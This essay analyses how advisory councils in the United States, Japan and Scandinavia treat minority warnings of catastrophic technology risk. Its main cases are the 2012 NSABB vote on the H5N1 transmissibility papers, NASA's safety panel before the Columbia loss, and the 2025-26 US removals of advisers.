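# How government advisory councils treat minority expert warnings about catastrophic technology risk

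## What an advisory council is and what counts as a minority warning

An advisory council is a body of mostly outside members that a government sets up to advise it, with no power to make decisions. Governments have relied heavily on such councils since the Second World War, on subjects including vaccines, air pollution, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The members are usually academics, with some people from industry, interest groups or the civil service. They hear evidence, agree on a text and give it to a minister or an agency, which is free to reject their advice.

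A catastrophic technology risk is a chance, often small or disputed, that a technology will cause mass death or comparable large-scale harm. A minority warning is an assessment, by some council members or by experts the council hears, that such a risk is more serious than the council's majority accepts. The warning may be recorded in a minority opinion, a written statement by the members who disagree, or it may not be recorded at all.

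How long a member can keep raising a warning depends partly on the kind of body she sits on. A standing council continues from one question to the next, so she can repeat her warning the next year if the ministry reappoints her. A one-off commission reports on a single question and dissolves before the government replies, so it cannot object to the reply. Stakeholder forums collect the positions of affected groups. Swedish inquiries, for example, often consult a "reference group" of stakeholders that has no say in the findings. Scientific assessment panels summarise what the research supports and try to avoid making recommendations. The best known, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, describes its aim as "policy-relevant, and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". In practice the types overlap, and many councils both review literature and include stakeholders.

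### Three legal settings

In the United States, the main law on advisory committees is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), Congress passed it out of concern that the committees had proliferated and that their workings were neither consistent nor transparent. There were still 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023.

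The current text in the U.S. Code, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), bars a committee from meeting until it has filed a charter stating its objectives, scope, duties and the official it reports to. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it if they judge this to be in the public interest. For committees that advise agencies, the officer also approves the agenda. Meetings are open to the public unless the President or the agency head closes one and gives written reasons, and the committee must keep detailed minutes. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences are exempt from these rules, but an agency may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled that committee.

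Open meetings help a dissenter, because a worry voiced there reaches the audience and should be recorded in the minutes. The balance rule is harder to rely on. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that people have sued over the rule, and that it remains an open question whether the 1972 Act itself gives anyone a right to sue.

Japan's ministry councils, the *shingikai*, are based on Article 8 of the *National Government Organization Act* (1948, Japanese Law Translation), which lets a ministry set up a council of people with relevant expertise to deliberate on important matters. According to an overview by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, these councils make recommendations and give opinions, while commissions under Article 3 of the same law can give orders to businesses. Some advisory bodies, such as the Food Safety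 Commission, also have own-initiative power, the right to examine a question that the government has not asked.

Japan tightened its rules on advisory councils at the end of the 1990s. Article 30 of a 1998 reform law, reproduced by the education and science ministry (MEXT, 1998), required the government to abolish policy councils in principle, keep only the necessary minimum, and open either the meetings or the minutes to the public. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' later operating guidelines, *審議会等の運営に関する指針*, call for a fair balance of opinion and experience, say ministries should avoid appointing their own people, and cap a member's continuous service at ten years. They also state that the final decision on policy belongs to the Cabinet or the minister.

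Sweden and Norway prepare much of their legislation through commissions of inquiry. *Public inquiries in Sweden and Norway* (Pronin 2025), a study for the Scottish Parliament, counts 3,010 Swedish inquiries appointed between 1990 and 2016, of which only 16 or 17 resembled a British investigation of a disaster or scandal. The Swedish Cabinet issues a directive that sets the question and the deadline, and the responsible minister usually picks the members. Commissioners often settle points by majority vote, and those who disagree can say so in the report. The ministry then invites written comments on the report for at least three months. The government does not have to follow the commission's recommendations. Norway's system is similar, with the ministry drafting the terms and selecting the members.

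### Minority in what sense

People easily confuse three meanings of "minority". A minority view can be one that few members of the council hold, one that few experts in the field hold, or one that contradicts the ministry that asked for the advice, whatever the experts think.

The American swine flu affair of 1976 shows how far these can come apart. As the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, tells it, a soldier at Fort Dix died of swine flu, and the committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control on immunization recommended producing a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The agency's director came to favour vaccinating the entire population. Holding the vaccine back was the council's own recommendation, so it was no minority view there. Forecasts of a pandemic were largely conjecture, so it defied no settled opinion in the field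 either. It was a minority view against the agency and in no other sense. (It was also the calmer view, whereas a minority warning is by definition the graver one.)

The distinction matters for judging a council. If a lone member speaks for most of the field, the appointments were probably flawed. If the panel and the field both reject a warning, it may be mistaken, and a council that declines to endorse it has done its job. If the whole council shares a fear that the ministry does not, the warning is not a minority one, but it is a very good test of whether the council will stand up to the ministry.

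### Neutral and useful

Councils also face two conflicting expectations. The public and the government want advice to be neutral, by which Pamuk means that advisers refrain from moral and political judgments. They also want it to be useful in helping the government set and reach its goals. Pamuk's argument that nobody can fully meet both expectations is roughly that evidence never proves a general claim outright, so an adviser has to judge when there is enough of it. How much is enough depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse, which is a question of values.

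This problem has practical consequences for catastrophic risks. Suppose an accident has one chance in a thousand of killing a million people. Its expected death toll is 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000,000), the same as that of an accident certain to kill a thousand. A council that reports only what the evidence firmly supports will be tempted to leave this risk out, and a minister who cares a great deal about avoiding the worst case then won't hear about it from the council. If the council includes and stresses the risk, critics can reply, with some justification, that a handful of unelected experts has decided how cautious the whole country should be.

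The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that advisers can stay close to neutral if they report their uncertainty carefully and weaken each claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. Pamuk objects that important but tenuous findings get lost this way, and that officials may ignore what is left. Heather Douglas, also a philosopher, argues by contrast that advisers have a moral duty to emphasise a danger when missing a real one would be worse than raising a false alarm. If she is right, councils should give catastrophic warnings a good deal of prominence even when the evidence is thin. Pamuk replies that Douglas's example, a toxic air pollutant, looks easy only because society has already agreed to be cautious about pollution, but there is no such agreement about new technologies.

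That answer seems correct, but it is a reason for somebody outside the council to see the judgment being made, not for the council to keep quiet. In early 2020, senior American health advisers told the public that masks did not work. The evidence was uncertain, and they had weighed it against the danger of running down supplies for health workers. They mentioned neither, and when they reversed themselves in April, many people no longer listened.

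### The six stages

A warning has to get through six stages: the question put to the council, the appointments, the drafting, the decision rule, publication and the government's response. For example, an engineer who believes that a reactor design can fail in a way nobody has planned for needs a question broad enough to include her concern. The council's mandate, the written statement of what it may or must examine, might cover whether to build the reactor or only where to build it. She also needs a seat on the council, or at least an invitation to give evidence, and the ministry usually controls the seats.

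Her point is then generally written down by the secretariat, the staff who prepare the council's meetings, papers and drafts. They are often officials of the ministry the council advises. A page of argument can shrink to half a sentence between drafts without a vote. What happens next depends on how the council makes decisions. If it works by consensus, she can refuse to agree, or her colleagues can wear her down. If it votes, she loses, but the vote count may be recorded. Some chairs settle the text themselves.

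Publication determines whether anyone outside the council learns that a member disagreed. The government's response comes last, and may be a change of plan, a reasoned refusal or silence. United States law requires a response only to presidential committees. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President must tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he proposes nothing.

Early failures are harder to detect than late ones. If a ministry never appoints the engineer who would have given a warning, there is no published warning for a minister to reject openly.

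### Challenge or ratification

The literature contains two competing accounts of what councils do. In the first, councils challenge ministries because outside experts do not owe their careers to the government, know things that officials do not, and can embarrass a minister who ignores them. *Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, credits science advice with the phasing-out of lead in paint and petrol. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, agree that expert groups can reject the government's definition of a problem and propose solutions it does not want, which gives governments a motive to control them.

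The other account is that councils mostly ratify, meaning that they approve a position the ministry had already reached, without changing its substance. The Japanese Cabinet's *審議会等の整理合理化に関する基本的計画* (1999), a plan to reduce the number of councils, records the criticism that they serve as a *kakuremino*, a cloak that hides the ministry. The University of Gothenburg's *Setting the agenda in the Swedish Riksdag* reports that academics and journalists in Sweden have long worried that commissions have turned from places of compromise and problem-solving into a way to prop up policies already decided.

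The accounts lead one to expect different things at each stage.

| Stage | If councils challenge | If councils ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The mandate leaves room for the worst case | The mandate takes the main decision as given |
| Appointment | Known critics get seats, and return after disagreeing | Critics are rare and do not return |
| Drafting | The substance changes between the first draft and the last | The final text stays close to the ministry's first paper |
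| Decision rule | Disagreement shows up in votes or wording | The council is unanimous even where the field is split |
| Publication | The warning appears with the report | The warning surfaces years later, if ever |
| Government response | The ministry changes course or argues back | The ministry announces what it had already planned |

Most real councils will fall somewhere between the columns, as Swedish commissions do. *Conflict-resolvers or tools of electoral struggle*, a working paper on those commissions from 1990 to 2016, finds that governments have tightened control by issuing more directives, but finds no sign that they use commissions as tactical electoral tools.

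Agreement between a council and its ministry is weak evidence that the council merely ratifies the ministry's view, because the ministry may have been right. Evidence of government control is also inconclusive. Hesstvedt and Christensen combined data on 413 Norwegian commissions with 26 interviews, and found that politicians and officials steer commissions through the mandate, the choice of members and the secretariat, but they could not tell whether the steering changed the advice. None of the civil servants they interviewed could recall a minister interfering with a commission at work. This may mean that commissions are independent, or that ministers had no need to interfere because they had already approved the mandate and the members. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, offer some support for the second explanation. They matched more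 than 15,000 Norwegian commission members against lists of election candidates, and argue that the membership is more partisan than scholars had assumed.

The bigger obstacle is unpublished dissent. A unanimous report may mean that no member was worried, or that a worried member gave way. It may also mean that the members never let themselves consider the alarming option, in which case there was no draft recommending it to suppress. Pamuk notes that Britain's main scientific advisory group did not seriously consider a lockdown in early 2020, partly because members assumed that the public and politicians would not accept one.

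Pamuk concedes that published dissents are too rare to show how they affect policy, and those that come to light are not a fair sample. In 1976 the director of the Centers for Disease Control polled his committee by telephone, and every member agreed to mass vaccination or at least did not object. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of a rare nerve disorder. Only afterwards did several members admit that they had thought a pandemic unlikely. If the pandemic had come, it is hard to imagine that they would have volunteered this or that anyone would have asked. Known dissents therefore probably include a disproportionate share that proved correct, and a simple count of them would overstate how often dissenters are right.

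## Who decides what the council is asked

The ministry that appoints a council usually writes its question too, and the wording can exclude a warning before any member has heard it. If a council may discuss only where to build a reactor, and an engineer on the council doubts the design, the chair can set her doubts aside without disputing them by correctly pointing out that the council is there to discuss sites.

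The list of options can also exclude a minority warning. A council that must choose between two designs has no place for the opinion that neither is safe. Short deadlines favor reassurance because it can rest on existing evidence, while a warning about an unfamiliar danger needs new investigation. The choice of speakers matters too. If they all build reactors for a living, the council will hear mostly about how well reactors run.

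All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Ministries need advice on their current decisions in time to make them, and the people who know most about a technology are often the people who make it. A council that reopened every settled question would be of little use. Because each restriction tends to have a respectable reason, it is hard to tell a sensible mandate from one that protects the ministry.

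### Councils that can ask their own questions

The obvious remedy is to let councils consider questions on their own initiative. A council with this power, such as Japan's Food Safety Commission, can answer the narrow question and then take up the wider one. The EU's scientific panel on AI has a version of the power, since it can send alerts without being asked. On a council without it, a worried member has to persuade the ministry to ask the wider question. Nobody seems to have counted how often councils use the power, so estimates of its practical value are largely guesswork.

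Some American boards come fairly close to having the right to choose their own subjects. The National Biodefense Science Board advises the US health secretary on biological and other threats. According to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the board has a standing duty to advise on current and future trends, makes research recommendations when the secretary requests them, and reports to committees of Congress as well as to the department. This gives it no explicit right to choose its subjects, but a member could at least argue that a new danger was a trend.

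The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has less freedom to choose its own questions. It advises the US government on the safety and security of biological research, and is run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large government funder of that research. NIH's web page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, describes the board as addressing issues "at the request of the United States Government". But under the statute that Congress passed in December 2022, which PolicyRisk's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* reproduces, the board "shall provide" advice on the oversight of biomedical research, and most of that work does not require a request.

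But under the board's 2024 charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and prepares and approves every agenda. The charter also estimates staff support at 0.2 of a person-year, or about one working day a week, so even if the board had a clear right to open its own inquiry, it would probably lack the staff to carry it out. In 2012, a senator asked Paul Keim, then the board's acting chair, whether it might help with some White House reviews. Keim replied, amid laughter, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do," and said the board did nothing it was not asked to do, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Biological Security* (2012).

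### The bird flu papers

The senators had called that hearing because of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but nearly 60 percent of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003 had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, which had so far limited the danger. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

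The work showed that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had known for certain. It might help health officials anticipate a pandemic, but it might also lead to one through deliberate misuse or a laboratory accident.

The papers reached the board in October 2011. Keim told the Senate committee that the members unanimously opposed publishing them as written, then recommended, by a split vote, publishing versions with key elements removed. The advice became public in December and was not binding. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from the news service of the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), reports that NIH agreed with the advice and both journals held off publishing.

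A board with many academic scientists on it recommended secrecy for research that its own sponsor had paid for, which is some evidence against the view that councils only ratify. But NIH accepted the advice, so the episode doesn't show how the agency treats advice it dislikes.

The question also came very late, when the viruses already existed and the board could decide only how much to publish. Keim said that if he could do it again, he would make sure a review took place long before the papers reached the board. He also said the work had been too much for the time allowed. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publication of Fouchier's paper, told the senators he hoped the board would rarely again join the process after researchers had submitted their manuscripts.

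### The vote of March 2012

At a World Health Organization technical consultation in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified several points. They then revised their papers, and the health department reconvened the board in closed session on 29 and 30 March. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the board's charge, which was to assess the revised manuscripts' potential for misuse, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and say whether and to what extent to communicate them.

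All 18 voting members supported publishing the paper by Kawaoka's team, which had used less virulent strains. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New information from the field suggested that the findings could improve surveillance and help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also worried that other countries might stop cooperating on pandemic preparedness if the United States seemed to be holding back useful health information. On the day the meeting opened, the government had also issued a new policy for spotting risky research early.

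The six dissenters called the same manuscript's data "immediately and directly enabling". The altered viruses appeared to them as dangerous as the natural strain. They expected few benefits soon, since existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, and the changes seen in a laboratory might not be the ones that occur in nature. Some of this disagreement carried over into the Senate hearing, where Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, stressed that the virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Inglesby pointed out that it did kill ferrets when researchers put it directly into their airways. Both statements can be true, and it isn't obvious which result better predicts what would happen in people.

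The board printed the minority's reasons next to the majority's, so nobody suppressed the warning. The later complaint concerned how the meeting had been set up.

### Osterholm's letter and the reply

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, wrote to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, on 12 April 2012, and the letter leaked. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) comes from the centre Osterholm directs, but it quotes him at length. He believed that NIH's choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he added that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. In his view, officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

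Most of his specific objections concerned who was missing from the discussion. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves and had a stake in the board's decision. Nobody working directly on H5N1 surveillance had addressed the claim that publication would help it, and people in that field had told him publication would change little without major new resources. He called the classified security briefing incomplete and "useless". It had not covered the risk of irresponsible researchers repeating the experiments in poorly protected laboratories.

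Patterson answered point by point in a letter on 25 April, which CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises. She wrote that NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and could find no comment from Osterholm. He said he had tried to get certain senior flu experts invited, but she said NIH had received no suggestions from him. She also wrote that an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior official from the World Health Organization had covered surveillance, that the board's own members were impartial experts, and that many of them had told her the security briefing was thorough. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her statement that there was no "right answer" towards which NIH had tried to steer them.

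Osterholm's case on intent is weak. Nobody has produced an instruction to get a particular result, and he ignored the draft agenda, which undermines his complaint about the final one. He has a better case that the speakers were unbalanced, because Keim, the acting chair, largely agreed with him and told the senators that the witness list had been biased. The main speakers were the investigators, who wanted their work in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with them. Questions to Fouchier alone took up more than two of the roughly six hours available for witnesses. Keim did not think the imbalance mattered much, because scientists spend their careers finding flaws in other scientists' data.

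That answer is fair for the experiments. It is weaker for the claimed benefits, where the useful evidence would have come from people with no stake in the papers, and it fails for the security briefing. Keim said intelligence officials had been confident that publication added little risk and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences. He thought this greatly affected the members' decisions. Yet the supporting information had a higher classification than the briefing itself, so the members could not examine it and, in his words, "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". Fauci replied that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. The assessment may have been right, but the board's scientific expertise gave it no way to check a point that may have moved the most votes.

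Osterholm had accused NIH of putting off a hard decision. Patterson's strongest reply was that he was confusing the board's "very specific tasking about the two manuscripts" with a larger issue that needed international discussion. She described the task accurately, but the problem was that the task was so narrow. Osterholm revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about another result of the same kind, not yet in any manuscript. Osterholm asked what would be different when that one arrived. If a board judges each paper only by what it adds to the last, it may never see one that looks dangerous enough to stop, even if the series as a whole is.

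The board had also lost an option between the two meetings. The December plan had included a secure way for the government to pass the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. By the spring, according to Patterson's letter, the people discussing such a system had concluded that nobody could develop it quickly, if at all. Without it, removing the details meant keeping them from health officials in the affected countries as well as from terrorists. The charge still allowed the board to recommend partial publication, but the main argument for doing so had depended on a system that the board had no power to build.

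A fairer agenda might not have changed the result. Six members heard the same speakers and briefing and still voted no. The new data and the revisions were good reasons to reconsider, and members who changed their minds because of them acted as advisers should. The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May.

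### From the vote to 2026

The larger question came back in autumn 2014, when the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked the board how to evaluate such proposals. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, recounts that in 2016 the board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of this work that might produce a pandemic pathogen and needed extra oversight. The next year, the White House science office issued guidance for reviewing such projects before funding them. The board had now addressed something much closer to the question that the dispute over the two papers had left open, and it did so because the government asked.

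By then the board's membership had changed. In 2014 the government replaced the remaining founding members, who had sat through the H5N1 votes. Ordinary turnover could explain the change as well as those votes could, since the board first met in 2005 and its present charter sets terms of up to four years. Newcomers therefore took up the wider question without most of the people who had argued over the narrow one. NIH's list shows no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the closed meeting of March 2012.

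Later requests followed the same pattern. Officials asked the board to evaluate the rules on risky pathogen research, and in March 2023 it published a *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*. After the government issued a new policy in 2024, the board received a charge on AI and biology, covering how computational models might help someone design a dangerous pathogen and what could reduce that risk. The charge was broad enough to include the worst case. NIH's page lists one more meeting, in November 2024, and no report on the subject.

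In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office, in Executive Order 14292, to tighten oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH suspended funding for such projects in June. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026. It bans all federal funding for the research. According to ASPR's page of the same title (2026), the new policy replaces the 2024 policy, on which the board's AI charge was based.

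In 2012 the six dissenters wanted to withhold one paper. The government has now gone much further than they asked, but that does not make them right. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the new categories are broad and that shutting down the research will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. GAO found broad agreement that the research carries risks, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

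The new policy gives much of the board's former work to other bodies. Funding agencies are to set up a single independent review body, which will examine borderline proposals and recommend whether to fund them, normally within 90 days. This body can look beyond the proposals it is sent only by auditing up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the rules. Otherwise it judges projects one at a time against the policy's definition. An interagency group convened by the White House science office will handle AI and biology. Its officials can disagree among themselves, but the group has no outside members who could publish a dissent.

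The biosecurity board still exists in law, because the 2022 statute requires the health secretary to have one. NIH's page lists five voting members out of a possible 25. The page still shows the charter filed on 7 April 2024, which was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it.

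## Who is appointed, and who is dropped

A council with a broad mandate can still miss a danger if none of its members worries about it. The ministry usually decides who joins the council and who stays.

A well-documented example of how selection ordinarily works is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the American vaccine committee whose members the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) polled by telephone in 1976. A lawsuit over its membership put the details on record. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, by Brian Murphy (2026), the federal judge in the case, describes a process that historically took about two years. The agency emailed a call for candidates to 30 liaison organisations, current and past members, professional bodies and academic centres. Candidates sent a CV, letters of recommendation, and forms on ethics and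 conflicts of interest. A steering committee reviewed the candidates in depth and recommended nominees.

The process is careful, but it probably favours the well connected. Members tend to pass a call on to people they know, and a candidate with an unpopular opinion may struggle to find an eminent colleague who will vouch for her. This can happen even if nobody objects to the opinion.

### Conflicts of interest

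The United States appoints outside advisers in two main roles. "Special government employees" give their own expert judgment, and the agency reviews them for conflicts of interest. "Representatives" speak for an outside group, such as an industry, so people expect them to be partial.

In 2004 GAO found that some agencies were appointing experts as "representatives" of their own field of expertise, which let the experts skip the conflict-of-interest review. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that this was wrong, and GAO asked it to revise its 1982 guidance to say that a field of expertise generally does not count as a group that someone can represent. The following year, the Office of Government Ethics (2005) reported that some agencies had reclassified members. *Twisted Advice*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, argued that many committees still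 had members with significant financial conflicts. GAO had examined the agencies' checks and said it had not judged whether any particular committee had conflicts or lacked balance.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover financial ties more easily than firm beliefs. An engineer would have to declare working for a company that sells reactors, but not a thirty-year belief that reactors are safe. Officials can also use the language of conflicts of interest to exclude people. In 2025 the health department called medical societies "special interest groups" and ended their participation in the vaccine committee's working groups, which study the evidence and draft the wording the full committee votes on.

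### What "balance" means

The American balance rule covers "the functions to be performed" as well as points of view. Agencies can balance disciplines, affected interests, regions or opinions about the question itself, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that methods of ensuring balance vary.

A council's members can have varied backgrounds and still all hold the same opinion. A reactor council might have a physicist, a metallurgist, a geologist, a union official and a power company executive, each from a different part of the country, who all think the reactor is safe. The vaccine committee's balance plan sensibly lists paediatrics, internal medicine, nursing, consumer issues, and state and local health departments, among others, but it doesn't list opinions about vaccines.

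Agencies have an understandable reason to prefer this kind of balance. They can read a discipline or an employer off a CV, but asking candidates for their opinions starts to look like a political test. Agencies at least had to write down what they were trying to balance until December 2025, when, according to Murphy, the government dropped the requirement to prepare a balance plan.

### The chance that a panel misses a view

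If a ministry fills 12 seats at random from a large pool of qualified experts, and 10 percent of them believe a technology could cause a catastrophe, the chance that no member of the panel holds this belief is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. The chance that exactly one member does is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9^11, or about 38 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 34 percent.

So even a fair draw leaves the view out more than a quarter of the time, and about two panels in three have at most one member who holds it. A lone member has nobody to support her when the chair asks whether anyone shares her concern.

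Now suppose the ministry screens for "constructive" members, meaning people it expects to work towards an agreed text. All the unworried experts pass, but only half the worried ones do. Out of every 100 experts, 90 unworried and 5 worried ones remain, so the share of worried experts falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. The chance that the panel has no worried experts rises to 52 percent. If only one in five worried experts passes, that chance rises to 77 percent.

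| How the ministry fills 12 seats | No member holds the view | One does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Screen passes half of the holders | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Screen passes a fifth of the holders | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| One seat kept for a holder, the rest at random | 0% | 31% | 69% |

The pass rates are invented, and real ones would be very hard to measure. But a mild preference for agreeable colleagues, which most people putting together a committee would probably admit to, is enough to cut the chance of two worried members from about one in three to one in eight. Reserving a single seat, by contrast, doubles that chance.

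A single panel without a dissenter is weak evidence of screening, because random selection would produce such a panel fairly often. Several such panels are stronger evidence. If five panels were chosen independently at random, all five would lack a dissenter about 0.2 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent under the milder screen.

The choice of disciplines can matter more than either. Suppose 10 percent of reactor designers hold the worry but 40 percent of accident investigators do. If the ministry draws six members from each group instead of twelve reactor designers, the chance that no member holds the worry falls from 28 percent to about 2 percent (0.9^6 × 0.6^6). Whoever decides which professions count as qualified therefore has much influence over whether the view is represented, which is one reason to balance disciplines even when the aim is to balance views.

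### NASA's safety panel

A member can lose her seat when her term ends, when the agency changes the rules on terms, or when a minister dismisses her. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether her opinions were a reason.

After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise the head of NASA on hazards. In March 2002, the panel told NASA in its *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) that current and proposed budgets could not maintain even the existing level of safety on the space shuttle and the space station.

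Richard Blomberg, the panel's chair until 31 March, explained the finding to a House subcommittee the next month. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he said the shuttle programme was spending most of its resources on current flights and putting off upgrades, some of which would have directly reduced the risk of flying. He added that parts were ageing past their design lives and could start to fail in new ways, so the engineers' knowledge of the vehicle would slowly go out of date, and that experienced staff were retiring. A weld that nobody had inspected for many years had recently failed in a fuel line on a launch platform built for the Apollo programme. The failure only delayed a launch, but he warned that the programme might not be so lucky next time.

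Blomberg stressed that safety had not yet been compromised, and said he had never seen an operation as safety conscious as NASA's human spaceflight programmes. But he had "never been as concerned for Space Shuttle safety" in almost 15 years on the panel. Because nobody could measure where safe operation ended, he worried that well-meaning managers might pass that point without knowing it. He was not worried about the present flight, the next or perhaps the one after that.

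This was the whole panel's finding, so it was a minority view only against the agency.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way home, killing its crew of seven. Two days later *The New York Times* reported that NASA had fired five panel members and two consultants the previous year, after the warning about the budget, and that a sixth member had resigned in anger. Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003) reports that former panelists accused NASA of "institutional myopia" about their warnings. NASA officials acknowledged replacing the members but denied firing them, and said they had wanted fresh talent. The agency had decided in April 2001 to limit terms to six years, and several of those who left, including Blomberg, had served an average of 12.

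The dates favour NASA, which adopted the limit eleven months before the panel delivered its report and so cannot have been responding to it. Earlier criticism might have prompted the limit, since Blomberg said the panel had worried about the workforce for several years, but that is speculation. The loss of *Columbia* did not clearly prove the panel right either. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, a danger Blomberg had not described to Congress, though he had warned in general terms about failures nobody anticipated.

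The replacements are harder to defend. They included a former director of the Kennedy Space Center, a former shuttle commander and the engineer who had run shuttle processing at Kennedy in the 1990s. They may well have known the shuttle better than their predecessors did, but they came from the organisation whose judgment the panel was supposed to check. The panel had also lost the members who could say that 2002 was worse than any year since the late 1980s.

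In September 2003, after criticism from the accident investigators and Congress, all nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and both its consultants resigned. In NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), the new chair, Shirley McCarty, says the resignations would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel". SpaceNews reported that NASA then named a new panel and pointed out that none of its members was a current or former NASA employee or contractor, although the law allowed NASA members. NASA evidently now wanted its safety advisers to be more independent of the agency.

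### The American removals of 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the US government has removed advisers on a far larger scale. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) puts the number dismissed in the hundreds. Most of them worked on everyday health and environmental questions, but the law that governs their committees would also cover a council on pandemics or AI.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was among the first agencies to dismiss its advisers. In late January 2025 its acting head, James Payne, removed every member of its Science Advisory Board and of the committee that reviews the science behind air pollution limits. *Science at the Table* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticises the dismissals and does not mention any reason given by the agency. It also acknowledges that President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael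 Regan, replaced the members of both panels in 2021, and says he did so to bring back independent scientists whom the first Trump administration had sidelined. *President Trump’s War on Regulatory Science* (Lin, 2019) likewise argues that the first Trump administration skewed some committees towards industry.

The health department closed whole committees. *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 75 terminations out of 273 committees in 2025, including 49 at the National Institutes of Health. The biosecurity board survived. An agency can also sideline a committee it finds tiresome by not convening it. The Food and Drug Administration kept most of its committees but used them less, with 15 meeting days in 2025 against 41 in 2024. That decline began long before. The agency consulted its committees on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6 percent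 in 2021.

The vaccine committee's case went furthest in court. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. His department said this was to "restore public trust in vaccines". He appointed the first replacements two days later and others over the following months. Medical societies sued, arguing that most of the new members shared his opposition to vaccines and lacked the expertise for the job. The government replied that all of them had advanced degrees and that together they had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

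On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the societies would probably win. He found that only six of the 15 members then serving had any meaningful experience with vaccines, even on the most generous reading. He also criticized how the members had been chosen. The search had taken less than four months, and the department had published no notice in the Federal Register, ignored its own online application process, and given no explanation for departing from its usual procedures.

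The case is awkward for anyone who wants councils to make room for minority warnings. Kennedy could say he had done that by appointing people who thought a technology more dangerous than most of the field did. Murphy answered that balance means balance among points of view "within the relevant scientific community", and that a committee of non-experts does not represent those views at all.

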